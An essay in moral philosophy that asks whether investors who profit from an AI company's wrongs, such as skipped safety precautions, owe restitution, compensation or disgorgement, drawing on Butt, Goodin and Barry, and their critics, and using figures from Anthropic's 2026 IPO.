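# Benefiting from wrongdoing as a ground of responsibility for AI investors

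## What it means to gain from a wrong someone else committed

Moral and political philosophers disagree about whether people who benefit from a wrong someone else committed can, for that reason alone, have a duty to help put it right. The claim that they can is called the beneficiary pays principle. Philosophers have debated it mostly in connection with historical injustice and climate change, where the people who did the damage are often dead or hard to identify, while those who profited are alive and have money. The political theorist Daniel Butt defends a version in which sincerely opposing an injustice requires giving up what one gained from it. Some critics accept that many beneficiaries owe something, but attribute the duty to some other feature of their situation.

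Hardly any of this work deals with companies that build artificial intelligence. Their shareholders are a difficult test for the principle, since many have quickly made a lot of money from a technology that many experts think could do catastrophic harm. If a company has cut corners on safety, the investors who profited from it may have broken no rules and told no lies, and it is not obvious whether they owe anyone anything.

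### Three parties

In the simplest case, one person wrongs another and must then compensate the victim for the whole loss, even if it is far larger than the wrongdoer's gain. *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, by the philosophers Goodin and Barry, begins with this case and then adds a third person, who had no part in the wrong but benefited from it.

Suppose a restaurant owner spreads a false story that the café across the road has rats. The café loses most of its customers, and many of them go to the bakery next door, where the baker hasn't heard the story. The restaurant owner is the wrongdoer, the café owner is the victim, and the baker is an innocent beneficiary, someone who neither took part in the wrong nor acted wrongly in receiving the gain. If the baker finds out that the story is false and puts out extra tables for the café's old customers, the baker becomes a voluntary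 beneficiary, someone who knowingly accepts or seeks a gain they could have declined.

Someone might be responsible here on any of three grounds. The restaurant owner committed the wrong. A printer who printed leaflets about the rats, knowing the story was false, contributed to it. The baker only gained from it. Goodin and Barry carefully distinguish gain from contribution, because "benefiting from wrongdoing" brings to mind the receiver of stolen goods. They cite the jurist William Blackstone, who described an accessory after the fact as someone who knows of a felony and then shelters or assists the felon. Such a person has joined in the wrong, so any duty they have doesn't show whether gain alone would have been enough to create it.

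Not every gain that follows from a wrong counts as benefiting from it. In one of Goodin and Barry's cases, someone flies a plane into a building, and you step into a bar to escape the smoke. There you meet the business partner with whom you later make your fortune. You would never have met without the attack, but you received nothing that the victims lost, and Goodin and Barry treat the fortune as incidental to the crime. The baker's takings are different because they come from customers whom the lie drove out of the café.

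The baker did nothing wrong, but responsibility does not always imply wrongdoing. Calling someone responsible for a bad situation can mean that they are to blame for it or that it is their job to put it right. A landlord has to mend a boiler that broke through nobody's fault, and the tenant can fairly complain only if the landlord leaves it broken. Philosophers call this second kind remedial responsibility, a special duty to put a bad situation right that need not imply blame for it. People can acquire it by causing the trouble, by promising to deal with it, or sometimes just by being the only person able to help. The beneficiary pays principle adds benefiting from a wrong to that list. Its defenders already grant that the baker is innocent, so pointing this out does not refute the principle. The baker might still be to blame later, if the baker learns the truth, owes the café owner something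 and keeps the money anyway.

### Giving back, making good and giving up

What a beneficiary might owe depends on which remedy one has in mind, and ordinary speech runs several of them together.

Restitution is giving back a particular thing, or its traceable value, to the person entitled to it. In Goodin and Barry's example, a delivery driver misreads a "1" as a "7" and leaves your neighbour's case of wine on your doorstep. You must hand it over because it belongs to your neighbour, even though nobody has wronged anybody.

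Compensation makes up a victim's loss, regardless of what the payer gained. A driver who backs into a parked car pays for the repair even though they gained nothing from the collision.

Disgorgement means giving up a gain because of how it arose, regardless of what any victim lost. Suppose a caretaker secretly rents out a resident's parking space while the resident is abroad. The resident returns to find the space unchanged and has lost no money, but most people would say that the caretaker should not keep the rent.

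The three can require very different payments for the same event. Suppose the rat story cost the café $50,000 in profit and brought the bakery an extra $8,000. There is no case of wine to return, so restitution in the strict sense does not apply. Full compensation would take $50,000 from a baker who did nothing wrong and gained only $8,000. Disgorgement would take the $8,000 and leave the baker where they would have been without the lie. Goodin and Barry ask innocent beneficiaries to give up no more than their gain, but to give it up even when no victim can be found. The restaurant owner, as the wrongdoer, owes the café the whole loss. If the owner has vanished or gone bankrupt, the café will not recover the $42,000 that the baker's money does not cover unless someone else pays it.

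### Who profits from frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose models. Two of the most valuable are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale at $83 a share that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) described it as the largest stock-market debut on record. By the time the offering closed, Anthropic had sold more shares than it first announced. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put the proceeds at about $93.5 billion from the public and $26 billion from a group of corporate buyers. The shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026),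 which by simple proportion makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

OpenAI, which is still private, has delayed its expected stock-market listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. The new target valuation is still nearly 50% higher than the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March, a figure reported in La República's *OpenAI rebaja objetivo de valoración a US$1,25 billones* (2026).

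These people made their gains in very different ways. Early investors, including venture capital funds, funded the companies when shares were cheap and success was uncertain. Amazon's terms give some idea of the returns on early investment. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon lent Anthropic billions of dollars through notes it can exchange for shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the exchange price as about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. At the offering price of $83, the shares would be worth roughly forty or sixteen times the amount Amazon lent.

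Amazon is also one of the large corporate partners, which profit both from their shares in Anthropic and from doing business with it. Amazon and Google hold 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two stakes together at more than $300 billion at the offering price, with a paper gain of roughly $260 billion, and noted that both companies also rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models. The $26 billion from corporate buyers came from Google, Microsoft and five chip businesses, with Nvidia the largest contributor among them. All of this money went directly to Anthropic, so these firms helped to pay for whatever it does next. However, Amazon's and Google's shares carry economic rights but generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026),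 while a company belonging to the founders is set to hold 50.1% of the voting power.

Staff who receive part of their pay in shares or options are harder to classify as a group. A manager who decides to release a model before the tests are finished is a wrongdoer if that decision is wrong, whether or not they own shares. Someone who runs the payroll at the same company may be much more like the baker.

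Other investors buy their shares on the secondary market, where the money goes to the seller and the company receives nothing. Since November 19 anybody with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic this way. Many more people will soon own a little of it without having decided to, because on December 21 Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on the exchange. It joins under what MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) describes as fast-track rules. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow that index. Estimates of how much Anthropic stock they will buy run from roughly $6 billion, in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026), to more than $12 billion, a JPMorgan figure cited by the technology commentator Parekh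 (2026) in *AI*. Parekh complains that index funds have to buy regardless of the price. They also have to buy regardless of the company's conduct, and a saver whose pension is in such a fund may never learn that it holds the shares.

Of these groups, the pension saver looks most like an innocent beneficiary and the corporate partner least like one. People who bought shares in the public offering fall somewhere between. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned prospective investors about safety risks, so these buyers can hardly say that danger never came up. But investors can learn from such a warning that a business is risky without learning that it is doing wrong.

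### The wrongs in question

An AI company could wrong people by exposing them to a greater risk of serious harm than anyone may impose without their consent, and this might wrong them even if the harm never occurs. It could also skip precautions it owes, for instance by releasing a model before it has finished testing it or by guarding the model poorly against theft. Or it could train its models on books, pictures and code without the permission of the people who made them.

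Only the last of these has victims one could list, at least in principle. The other two may affect nearly everyone a little, which will make it much harder to say who should receive anything that investors give up.

Informed people disagree on the evidence about whether any AI company has done one of these things, and this section does not depend on one having done so. If a company did commit such a wrong, what would follow for the people who made money from it?

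Surveys of experts give little help in deciding whether investors owe something because they gained from a wrong. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds and asked how responsible seven kinds of actor are for dealing with 24 risks. The experts gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it. Investors were not among the seven. Cloud companies received comparatively low ratings, but the experts were judging them as infrastructure providers, not as shareholders. The survey defined responsibility in terms of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not separately consider whether someone might owe something because they had gained.

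### A fund with a $100 million stake

Suppose a fund invested $10 million in an AI company, and its stake is now worth $100 million. The company skipped precautions it had a duty to take. If it had taken them, the stake would be worth $70 million.

The gap could arise because testing takes time, and a company that waits may lose customers to one that does not. Saeri and colleagues argue more generally that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive losses alone, while society at large gets the benefit. A company that does not slow down avoids those losses, and its share price reflects some of the saving.

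The fund has gained $90 million. It would have gained $60 million of that if the company had behaved properly, and the other $30 million depends on the skipped precautions. The $30 million figure comes from comparing the fund's actual position with a baseline, here the value of the same stake in a company that took the care it owed. Someone who thinks the fund should never have invested in such a company will use a different baseline and get a larger number.

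The remedies differ here much as they did in the bakery example. If the wrong consists in exposing people to danger, the fund holds nothing that belongs to them, so it has nothing to give back. The amount needed to compensate the victims would depend on what happens to them. It might be zero if the danger passes, and more than every investor in the company could pay if it does not. Disgorgement would require the fund to give up the $30 million, on the baseline above, whatever happens to the victims.

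The fund may have contributed to the wrong as well as benefited from it, because it gave its $10 million to the company, which may have spent the money on the work it rushed. To consider gain alone, suppose instead that the fund bought its stake from an earlier shareholder, so the company received none of its money, and that the fund knew nothing about the precautions. The figures stay the same, but now only the $30 million connects the fund with the wrong.

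## Butt: opposing an injustice requires giving up what it brought you

The fund's $30 million raises the question of whether gain alone can create a duty. Butt (2007), in *On Benefiting from Injustice*, starts from an earlier argument about the same question. In 1973 Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring as a way of making amends to black people and women for past discrimination. An obvious objection is that the young white men who lose out did not do the discriminating. Thomson agreed that few of them had personally wronged anyone, but replied that "they have profited from the wrongs the community did". Some may have got into schools that kept others out, and the rest had at least grown up with the confidence of people whose rights nobody questioned. Thomson therefore thought it not entirely inappropriate that the burden of making amends should fall on them.

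Robert Fullinwider, another philosopher, answered in 1975 with an example. Your neighbour pays a crew in advance to repave a driveway and leaves a note saying which one. An enemy of your neighbour swaps the note for one that describes yours. You come home from holiday to a new driveway, your neighbour has paid and got nothing, and the enemy has disappeared. Fullinwider thought it would be generous of you to pay your neighbour back, but that you had no duty to, because you never asked for the driveway and had no chance to refuse it. He allowed that people who knowingly and willingly benefit from a wrong might be different, since they are perhaps "less than innocent".

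Butt thinks the story persuades people because it seems to offer only two answers, paying for the whole driveway or paying nothing. Suppose the work cost your neighbour £500 and added nothing to the value of your house, and you would have paid at most £200 for it. Having to pay £500 now would leave you £300 worse off than if the enemy had left the note alone, which would make you a victim too. You therefore owe at most £200, an amount that gives your neighbour some of the money back without leaving you worse off than if the note had been left alone.

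This is a duty of compensation, but, as with disgorgement, you never have to pay more than you gained. The money goes towards the neighbour's loss, so you also never have to pay more than the part of that loss that nobody else has made good.

### The island

The figures determine how much a beneficiary could owe, but Fullinwider objected to the claim that beneficiaries owe anything. Butt approaches that objection through cases of desperate need, because most of us already agree that somebody has to help in such cases and disagree only about who. The political philosopher David Miller had looked for principles for deciding who should help when no institution has assigned the job, using malnourished Iraqi children as one example. Miller found four connections that can give someone remedial responsibility: having caused the bad situation, being morally responsible for it, being able to relieve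 it, and belonging to the same community as those in need. When these pick out different people, Miller thought, we can only ask which connection seems stronger.

Butt argues for adding benefit as a fifth ground of responsibility with an example set on a remote island. Four farmers, A, B, C and D, each own a quarter of the land and have almost nothing to do with one another. Each needs 200 kilos a year of the one crop they live on. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos. The others work five hours a day and harvest 200 each. Then D, tired of even that much work, secretly diverts the island's underground river to steal water from B and C. The diversion is badly engineered, and the water flows away from C's and D's land to B's. At harvest A has the usual 700 kilos, B unexpectedly has 400, and C and D have nothing. D commits suicide. C will die unless someone provides 200 kilos.

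Neither A nor B caused this or is to blame for it, and the islanders have no real community, so the only ground left on Miller's list is the ability to help. A can spare 500 kilos and B can spare 200. Butt finds it hard to accept that A should therefore feed C, as the list seems to imply, because B's extra 200 kilos came from what D did to C. If B gives them to C, then A, B and C will all have exactly what they would have had if D had left the river alone.

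The case is persuasive, but partly because A worked long days in the fields. A earned their whole crop and B did nothing to earn the extra, so a reader who cared only about effort would also say that B should cover the loss.

Unlike C, many victims of wrongdoing are not starving. The café owner who lost customers to the story about rats may have savings to live on, and a society might then leave the owner to bear the loss. Butt replies that a wrong can distort who has what even when the person who gained did nothing wrong, and that corrective justice means undoing wrongful gains as well as wrongful losses. Someone could accept this and still ask why the baker must be the one to undo them.

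### Condemning a wrong and keeping its proceeds

Butt answers that being a moral agent involves an aversion to injustice and its lasting effects, as well as not committing injustices oneself. We condemn what the restaurant owner did largely because of the harm it caused, so we are committed to wanting the harm undone. Suppose the baker could undo part of it and end up no worse off than if nobody had told the lie. If the baker refuses because the money is nice to have, Butt writes, "the refusal undermines the condemnation," since the baker does not really hold the view of the lie that they profess.

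In one of Butt's examples, an unknown enemy tampers with a couple's will, so that the estate they meant for their child goes to a stranger. The stranger apologizes to the child and wishes aloud that the tampering had never happened, but keeps the estate. Butt thinks the apology is worse than empty, because it is incompatible with keeping the estate.

A beneficiary who refuses to give up the gain also stops being innocent. If it becomes clear that nobody else will help the café owner and the baker still keeps the money, Butt holds that the baker is treating the café owner unjustly and may owe something for that on top of the original gain.

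### Who pays first, and for what

The duty is also limited by the wrongdoer's obligation, which normally comes before anybody else's. If the restaurant owner pays the café in full, the baker owes nothing. Butt is a little unsure how strict this order should be, because a fairly minor wrong can cost one person a fortune and bring another a fortune while the wrongdoer gains nothing. It is not obvious that the wrongdoer should then pay all the compensation, even if they can afford to.

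Butt, following the philosopher George Sher, also requires the gains and losses to be what he calls automatic effects of the wrong. Sher imagined a student whom a law school unjustly rejects. The student could have applied again the next year but gives up, and ends up with a much worse career. The law school does not owe compensation for the part of the loss that comes from giving up. In Butt's own example, your childhood bully trips you up in the street and you respond by abandoning a lucrative career as a circus performer. The bully wronged you but does not owe you your circus earnings. By the same reasoning, if the baker puts the $8,000 into a second shop and makes it a success through years of work, much of what that shop earns is the baker's own doing.

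The gain can also be hard to measure. Whether you benefited from the driveway depends on whether you like it, and nobody else can check that. Butt concludes that courts would often find the duty hard to enforce, and that beneficiaries must ask themselves honestly how much they gained. They can get the answer wrong, and might be negligent if they never looked into where their advantages came from. Money is simpler, because anyone who receives it can exchange it for something they want. Butt also expects outsiders to judge more easily whether a corporation has gained than whether a person has.

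Even when limited to automatic effects, the duty covers a very large number of people. The baker spends some of the extra takings on flour, the miller hires another driver, and the driver's landlord gets the rent on time. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron called this spread the "contagion of injustice". Butt accepts that people who have benefited through market dealings share a duty to put things right, and suggests that even Western countries without colonies may owe something for colonialism. Butt concedes that such duties could be burdensome and sometimes practically impossible to carry out, which might be a reason for the state to compensate victims of crime automatically.

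Some of these beneficiaries should feel the duty more strongly than others. If the enemy switched the note partly to give you a driveway, the enemy has the unjust result they wanted for as long as you keep the benefit. Butt thinks we may see the duty more clearly when the wrongdoer intended the benefit, but he does not make that intention a condition of owing anything.

### What to say to people who feel no duty

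Butt's later paper, *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), takes its title from David Hume, who refused to pay a contractor for repairs he had never ordered. Hume argued that if such bills were valid, tradesmen could mend whatever they liked around Edinburgh and charge the owners. Butt agrees that the law should not let people force benefits on others and then collect payment. But Hume's contractor chose to do the work, unlike the neighbour in the driveway example, who did not choose to pave yours.

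The paper changes the example from a driveway to a hedge. Your neighbour leaves £1,000 and a note asking a topiarist to cut the neighbour's hedge into a peacock, but an enemy redirects the topiarist to your hedge. You had written to the same topiarist asking for the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. You come home and are delighted to find the peacock. When someone knocks, you expect the topiarist and open the door holding an envelope with £1,000 in it. Your neighbour is there instead, explains what happened and asks for the envelope.

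This time the gain plainly matches the loss, since you were about to spend the money anyway. Even so, Butt reports that audiences split, with some people feeling strongly that you must hand over the envelope and others strongly denying it. Some readers suspected that people felt this duty because the unposted letter was a sort of half-made contract, so Butt offers a version without the letter. In it, you mistake your own hedge for your neighbour's, admire it, and decide that you would pay up to £2,000 for one like it.

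Butt can answer anyone who thinks you should pay, but for some reason other than the benefit, by changing the example to remove that reason. People who deny that you have to pay are harder to answer. Butt suspects that many of them take "obligation" to mean something that others could force you to meet. They might still agree with the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy about a man who lounges by a swimming pool while a child drowns within arm's reach. Murphy was willing to say that the man violates no rights but is "a piece of moral slime". If people can deserve such blame without breaking an enforceable obligation, then the peacock's owner can too. Butt therefore offers a modified principle, under which people can be blameworthy for failing to give up, as compensation, benefits they involuntarily received from a wrong that harmed someone else. The principle leaves open whether the state or anyone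 else may make them pay.

The modified principle is easier to accept partly because it is a weaker claim than the one Butt made in 2007, that a beneficiary who keeps the money acts unjustly towards the victim. Someone could find the peacock's owner mean, and blame them for it, without thinking that the neighbour had any claim to the envelope.

Butt uses the strength of reasons to say where the duty stops. At the far end of a chain of transactions, the reasons to pay may be so weak that paying is kind but not required. They become strong enough for a duty when one person gains and another loses through the automatic effects of a wrong, and the wrongdoer is dead, has no money, or could not pay without falling below a decent minimum. They are stronger still if your own mother switched the notes for your benefit and then vanished, leaving no assets. Butt thinks there may also be weaker reasons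 to give up gains that came from other people's bad luck, or from harm that others did in blameless ignorance, such as some early greenhouse gas emissions. The duty is always owed to the people who lost out. Butt's principle does not require giving up a gain if doing so would do nothing to repair the effects of the wrong.

Butt developed the view further in the 2009 book *Rectifying International Injustice* and in chapters for the 2020 and 2025 editions of the anthology *Ethics in Practice*. The book, as Butt summarises it, treats benefit as one of three separate connections with past injustice. The others are holding property that someone else has inherited a right to, and belonging to a nation that has persistently failed to make amends. A person with neither of the other connections could still owe something because of what they gained.

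### Can someone regret a wrong and keep the gain?

Critics of Butt's case have most directly attacked its charge of inconsistency. In *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, Lindstad (2019) tests the charge with an example. A driver deliberately runs you over so that you will miss a job interview and Peter, the second-best candidate, will get the job. Peter learns of this only six months later, when the driver calls him to confess and then dies in a crash, leaving nothing of value. Lindstad shares the feeling that Peter has a special reason to help you, but Butt's argument doesn't seem to explain why he does.

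If Peter is truly sorry about what happened to you, he should be willing to help. But so should everyone else who is sorry. A millionaire who calls the story appalling and gives you nothing also shows little aversion to injustice. On this reading, Lindstad argues, how much people should do depends on how easily they can help, not on whether they gained.

Butt might instead appeal to the wish that the crime had never happened. Peter would not have the job in the world he wishes for, so perhaps consistency requires him to give up what it brings in. Lindstad replies that nobody can fulfil a wish about the past. Even if Peter gives away the money, the driver still ran you over. And condemning an act can't require regretting everything that followed from it, because then a woman whose father raped her mother would have to regret her own existence. Butt could say that she should compare her life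 with a world in which her parents conceived her willingly. But then people who profited from slavery could compare their position with a world in which Africans willingly crossed the ocean to work for nothing, and conclude that they owed nobody anything.

Lindstad accepts that condemning a wrong sometimes commits people to giving things back. In Butt's 2014 paper, a bully steals a child's ball and throws it into your garden. You can hardly call the theft wrong and keep the ball, because the ball belongs to the child, which is both why the theft was wrong and why you should return it. By contrast, Peter's salary did not belong to you, and it is not what made running you over wrong.

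Butt has a reply to most of these objections. Butt had already limited the argument to things people can transfer, which includes money but not their existence. The objection about the millionaire also overlooks the condition that paying must not leave you worse off than if the wrong had never happened. Any payment would leave a bystander worse off in that sense, whereas Peter can give up everything the job added to his income before he reaches that point. So the principle, as Butt states it, does single out beneficiaries.

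The argument gives no reason for measuring the sacrifice from that baseline. The millionaire would barely notice the payment, while Peter may now have a mortgage that he needs the job to pay. If what matters is how a payment would affect a person's life today, the millionaire should pay, much as A should under Miller's list.

Psychologically, people surely can regret a wrong and keep the gain. The baker may regret what happened to the café and still want the $8,000. Butt's charge of inconsistency fits people who refuse to help because the wrong has benefited them, but it is much less convincing against a baker who refuses because the rent is due. The argument does rule out one good excuse, though. Unlike a bystander, the baker can't fairly object that paying would mean bearing a loss from somebody else's crime, because the baker has no loss to bear. That makes it reasonable to ask the baker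 before asking a florist down the road, but it doesn't prove that the baker acts wrongly by refusing.

Other critics object to the same argument on different grounds. In *A Benefit Argument for Responsibilities to Rectify Injustice*, Neefus (2016) considers the appeal to consistency too vague and recasts the duty as a natural duty, which people have without agreeing to it and which circumstances can direct towards a particular victim. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen objects that the leading explanations prove too much, since they would also oblige victims to accept the money.

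### Why the beneficiary and not somebody else

A defender of the principle could drop the appeal to attitudes and base responsibility on the relation between the beneficiary and the wrong. Couto (2018), in *The Beneficiary Pays Principle and Strict Liability*, finds a model in strict liability law, under which people can owe compensation for harm they caused even when they were not at fault.

Couto imagines that Elisabeth pushes Betty into the road and leaves the country. Adam, riding by on a motorcycle, hits Betty through no fault of his own. Betty misses the final interview for an enviable job, and Jennifer, the only other candidate, gets it. Strict liability would make Adam pay, although he is as innocent as Jennifer. Couto points out that both are causally connected to Betty's injury, Adam because he hit her and Jennifer because she got the job as a result. If a causal connection can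 be enough for Adam to owe something, perhaps it can be enough for Jennifer too.

A causal connection to a wrong is not enough to create a duty to its victim. Suppose someone throws a stone that damages two neighbouring gardens, and because of the damage one of the owners, Leïla, finds a piece of gold worth just enough to cover her own loss and trouble. She is causally connected to the wrong done to her neighbour, but she owes her neighbour nothing because she has not come out ahead.

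One argument for strict liability is that leaving an innocent victim with the whole loss would be even more unjust than holding someone liable without fault. Couto considers extending this argument to beneficiaries but rejects it. It shows only that the victim should not bear the loss alone, which is no reason to choose beneficiaries over any other group, such as people who share the victim's birthday.

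The argument Couto does endorse starts from how people feel about harm they did not mean to cause. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child without being at fault. Friends would rightly try to comfort the driver, but would have doubts about one who too quickly felt like any other spectator. The legal philosopher John Gardner explained such reactions by arguing that when you fail to do what you had reason to do, even blamelessly, the reason remains and becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as repairing the damage. Couto suggests that when a wrongdoer cannot act on that reason, it may pass to the people who hold the benefits of the wrong.

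To show that beneficiaries also have a special relation to a wrong, Couto imagines terrorists who decide to post €10,000 cheques to ten people chosen at random if their attack severely injures enough people. One arrives at your house. Most of us would not feel free to spend it as we pleased, and if we met one of the injured, we would feel we owed them at least an explanation, whereas someone who had only read about the attack would not.

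The example is powerful but unusually favourable to the argument, since the terrorists meant the recipients to gain and the payment was part of their plan. Couto acknowledges that such an intention may strengthen the connection. Another difference is that the lorry driver was driving, whereas beneficiaries may have done nothing. Couto answers that some causes are passive too, and that a beneficiary later decides whether to keep the gain. But deciding to keep something is wrong only if you already ought to give it up, which is the point in dispute. Couto rightly draws only a conditional conclusion, that people who accept this kind of argument for strict liability have a strong initial reason to accept it for benefiting. Many philosophers do not accept it for strict liability.

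Bazargan-Forward's conference handout *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?* (2020) starts with what the victim can claim. On this account, a wrongdoer who harms someone sometimes also extracts a service from them without their consent, and the victim can claim the value of that service as well as the cost of repairing the damage. The total is the repair cost (D) plus what the wrong was worth to the wrongdoer (VW) and to the innocent beneficiary (VB). The wrongdoer owes D + VW and the beneficiary owes VB.

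In one of the handout's cases, a ton of bricks blocks the way to a river. Someone who wants to reach the water has the bricks dumped on the victim's land, and disposing of them properly will cost $7,500. A neighbour who lives by the river and knew nothing of the plan can now reach it too. If access is worth $400 to the wrongdoer and $300 to the neighbour, the victim can claim $8,200, of which the wrongdoer owes $7,900 and the neighbour $300.

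On Butt's view, the neighbour would owe nothing once the wrongdoer has paid the $7,500, because the victim would have no loss left to make good. On Bazargan-Forward's formula, the neighbour still owes the $300. The formula can produce a debt even when D is zero, as when someone takes a short cut across a private meadow to catch a bus and leaves no trace. In an online exchange, the philosopher Abe Roth asked why the money should go to this victim and not to a needier one. Bazargan-Forward replied that the duty is to the specific person whose setback benefited you.

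The formula counts only what the handout calls non-generative benefits. The purpose of this restriction seems clearest in a case about Harvard Law School. A bribe keeps a rival out, an innocent applicant gets the place, and that applicant then earns millions through years of hard work as a trial lawyer. Although the applicant got the place because of the wrong, most of the millions came from the work. In a harder case, a suicide bomber maims someone, and a passer-by who takes a detour because of the explosion finds a $100 bill. Read literally, the formula might make the passer-by owe the victim $100, which is hard to believe. A deeper problem is that Bazargan-Forward says people owe compensation only if they are morally responsible for adding to what the victim can claim, and it is hard to see how someone who gained without knowing it could be responsible for that.

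### What the fund would owe

Butt writes about driveways, islands and former empires, not shareholders, so applying his view to the fund extends it. In the version where the fund innocently bought its stake from an earlier shareholder, only the extra $30 million connects the fund with the wrong.

On Butt's view, the fund would have to give up at most $30 million, provided that this gain is an automatic effect of the skipped precautions and not, say, a reward for the fund's own efforts. The fund could not claim that it had no use for the gain, as the owner of an unwanted driveway could. If the managers rushed the work to raise the share price, they meant to enrich the shareholders, and the fund is closer to the child whose mother switched the notes than to a passer-by. The company's landlord and chip suppliers may also have gained, but perhaps nobody rushed the work for their benefit.

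Butt counts people as victims only if a wrong has both wronged and harmed them, so the fund would owe nothing yet if nobody had been harmed. Anyone who had been harmed would have to seek compensation from the company first. If the company paid them in full, the fund would have no further duty, although the payment would probably lower the value of the fund's shares.

Suppose the harm is so great that the company goes bankrupt. Butt's principle should matter most here, because the wrongdoer can no longer pay. But a fund that still holds its shares owes nothing under the principle, because the wrong has left it worse off. Its stake is now worthless, and would have been worth $70 million if the company had been careful. A fund that sold its stake for $100 million before the collapse still has the extra $30 million, so under Butt's principle the victims should seek compensation from that fund.

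The company might also survive and refuse to pay. Then the fund could owe the victims up to $30 million while still holding the shares. If the fund knew this and kept the money, it would no longer be an innocent beneficiary.

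## Goodin and Barry: wrongful gains must be given up even when no victim can be found

Goodin and Barry think beneficiaries have a reason to give up a wrongful gain that doesn't depend on anyone still suffering a loss, though they want the money to go to the victims where possible. Butt, by contrast, thinks beneficiaries may keep a gain if giving it up would repair nothing, for instance because nobody can find the victims. Goodin and Barry argue for their view in their 2014 paper with a story about a bribe, in which they vary the number of people involved.

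### The bribe

Suppose your father bribed a Harvard official to admit you. You certainly wouldn't have got in otherwise, and your life has gone much better because you did. At 50, while sorting out his estate, you find the letters and the cancelled cheque. Harvard's archives show who was next on the waiting list. The rejection devastated him. He became a car mechanic, has been in and out of jail, and has had a mostly unhappy life. Harvard had taken every reasonable precaution against corruption, so you can't pass the responsibility to the university.

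You can't give him back 30 years, or hand over your education as you could your neighbour's case of wine. But Goodin and Barry think you have good reason to give him money, and more reason than if a clerk had admitted you by mistake. Butt would agree that you owe him something, since you gained what he lost and you know who he is.

Now suppose ten people in your year, including you, got in through bribes, and the files show which ten applicants would otherwise have got in. Nobody can tell which bribe kept out which applicant. Goodin and Barry say the ten of you should pool what you owe and share it among the ten victims, either equally or with more for those whose lives went worst. All the money still passes from people who gained to people who lost, so someone who cares only about compensation can accept this.

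The difficulty starts when there are more possible victims than actual ones. In the case of a single bribe, suppose that a fire has destroyed the waiting list, and you can find out only the names of the 1,000 applicants whom Harvard rejected that year. One of them lost a place to you, and the other 999 would have been rejected anyway. If you divided $100,000 equally among all 1,000, the victim would get $100 and the other $99,900 would go to people the bribe never affected.

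Goodin and Barry admit that it isn't clear who should receive the money, but they insist that you must still give it up, because not knowing whom to pay is no reason to keep it. They also regard this duty as fairly strong. The fact that paying would cost you a little, or that you could do a little good with the money yourself, wouldn't easily excuse you from it.

Goodin and Barry then turn from tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to the law on the proceeds of crime. They point out that this law applies whether or not there is still a victim to return the money to.

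The two models lead to very different conclusions in Goodin and Barry's next case. Suppose that one year Harvard admitted ten people through bribes and turned away only one applicant, who would have got in if any one of the ten had not. Each of the ten gained $100,000, and the rejected applicant lost $100,000. To compensate him, the ten would have to pay only $10,000 each, or one could pay the whole amount and the other nine nothing. Goodin and Barry think that each of the ten should give up the full $100,000.

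Goodin and Barry argue that people who do wrong, or benefit from it, shouldn't owe less because many others are doing the same. If the families could divide what they owe among themselves, a father planning a bribe would have a reason to recruit others. This is convincing about the fathers but less so about their children, who recruited nobody and whose payment isn't supposed to be a penalty. But a father who bribes an official usually does it for his child's sake, so he has less reason to do it if he expects the child to have to give up the gain.

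### The money left over

The ten have now given up $1 million, and the victim has lost $100,000. Giving him all of it would pay him ten times his loss, and he would himself profit from an injustice, as a referee pointed out to Goodin and Barry. They suggest putting the other $900,000 into a reserve for years when there are more victims than beneficiaries, or spending it on better safeguards against bribery in the admissions office.

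Future applicants would gain from those safeguards, so they too might be benefiting from the old bribes, as Goodin and Barry accept. But these applicants would not be gaining at the victim's expense, and the money would help protect other people from the same treatment.

The idea of paying for safeguards seems to suit AI companies, though Goodin and Barry do not write about them. If a company's skipped precautions put millions of people at slightly greater risk, nobody could sensibly divide the fund's $30 million among them. The money could instead pay for testing models or protecting them from theft, which would help the sort of people the company had endangered. But the company already has a duty to take those precautions. If its investors paid for them, the company would escape a cost it should bear, and investors who still held shares would get some of their money back through the share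 price. Paying independent testers would largely avoid both problems.

In a footnote, Goodin and Barry add that the ten should give up their gains even if Harvard made room for them by admitting ten more students than usual, so that the bribes kept no applicant out. In the case of the fire, by contrast, there is a victim, but nobody can identify them.

### How much the gain was worth

In their view, you should give up the cash equivalent of what Harvard was worth to you. This includes whatever you could not have had without it, such as a higher salary, social status, useful contacts and perhaps even a spouse. If you hated Harvard and got nothing out of it, you owe the victim nothing as a beneficiary, however much he lost and even if he deserves compensation.

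Only the recipient knows how much they gained, and they have a reason to understate it. Goodin and Barry therefore accept that a practical rule might have to measure the gain by something other than its value to the recipient, but they want that value to guide the choice of rule.

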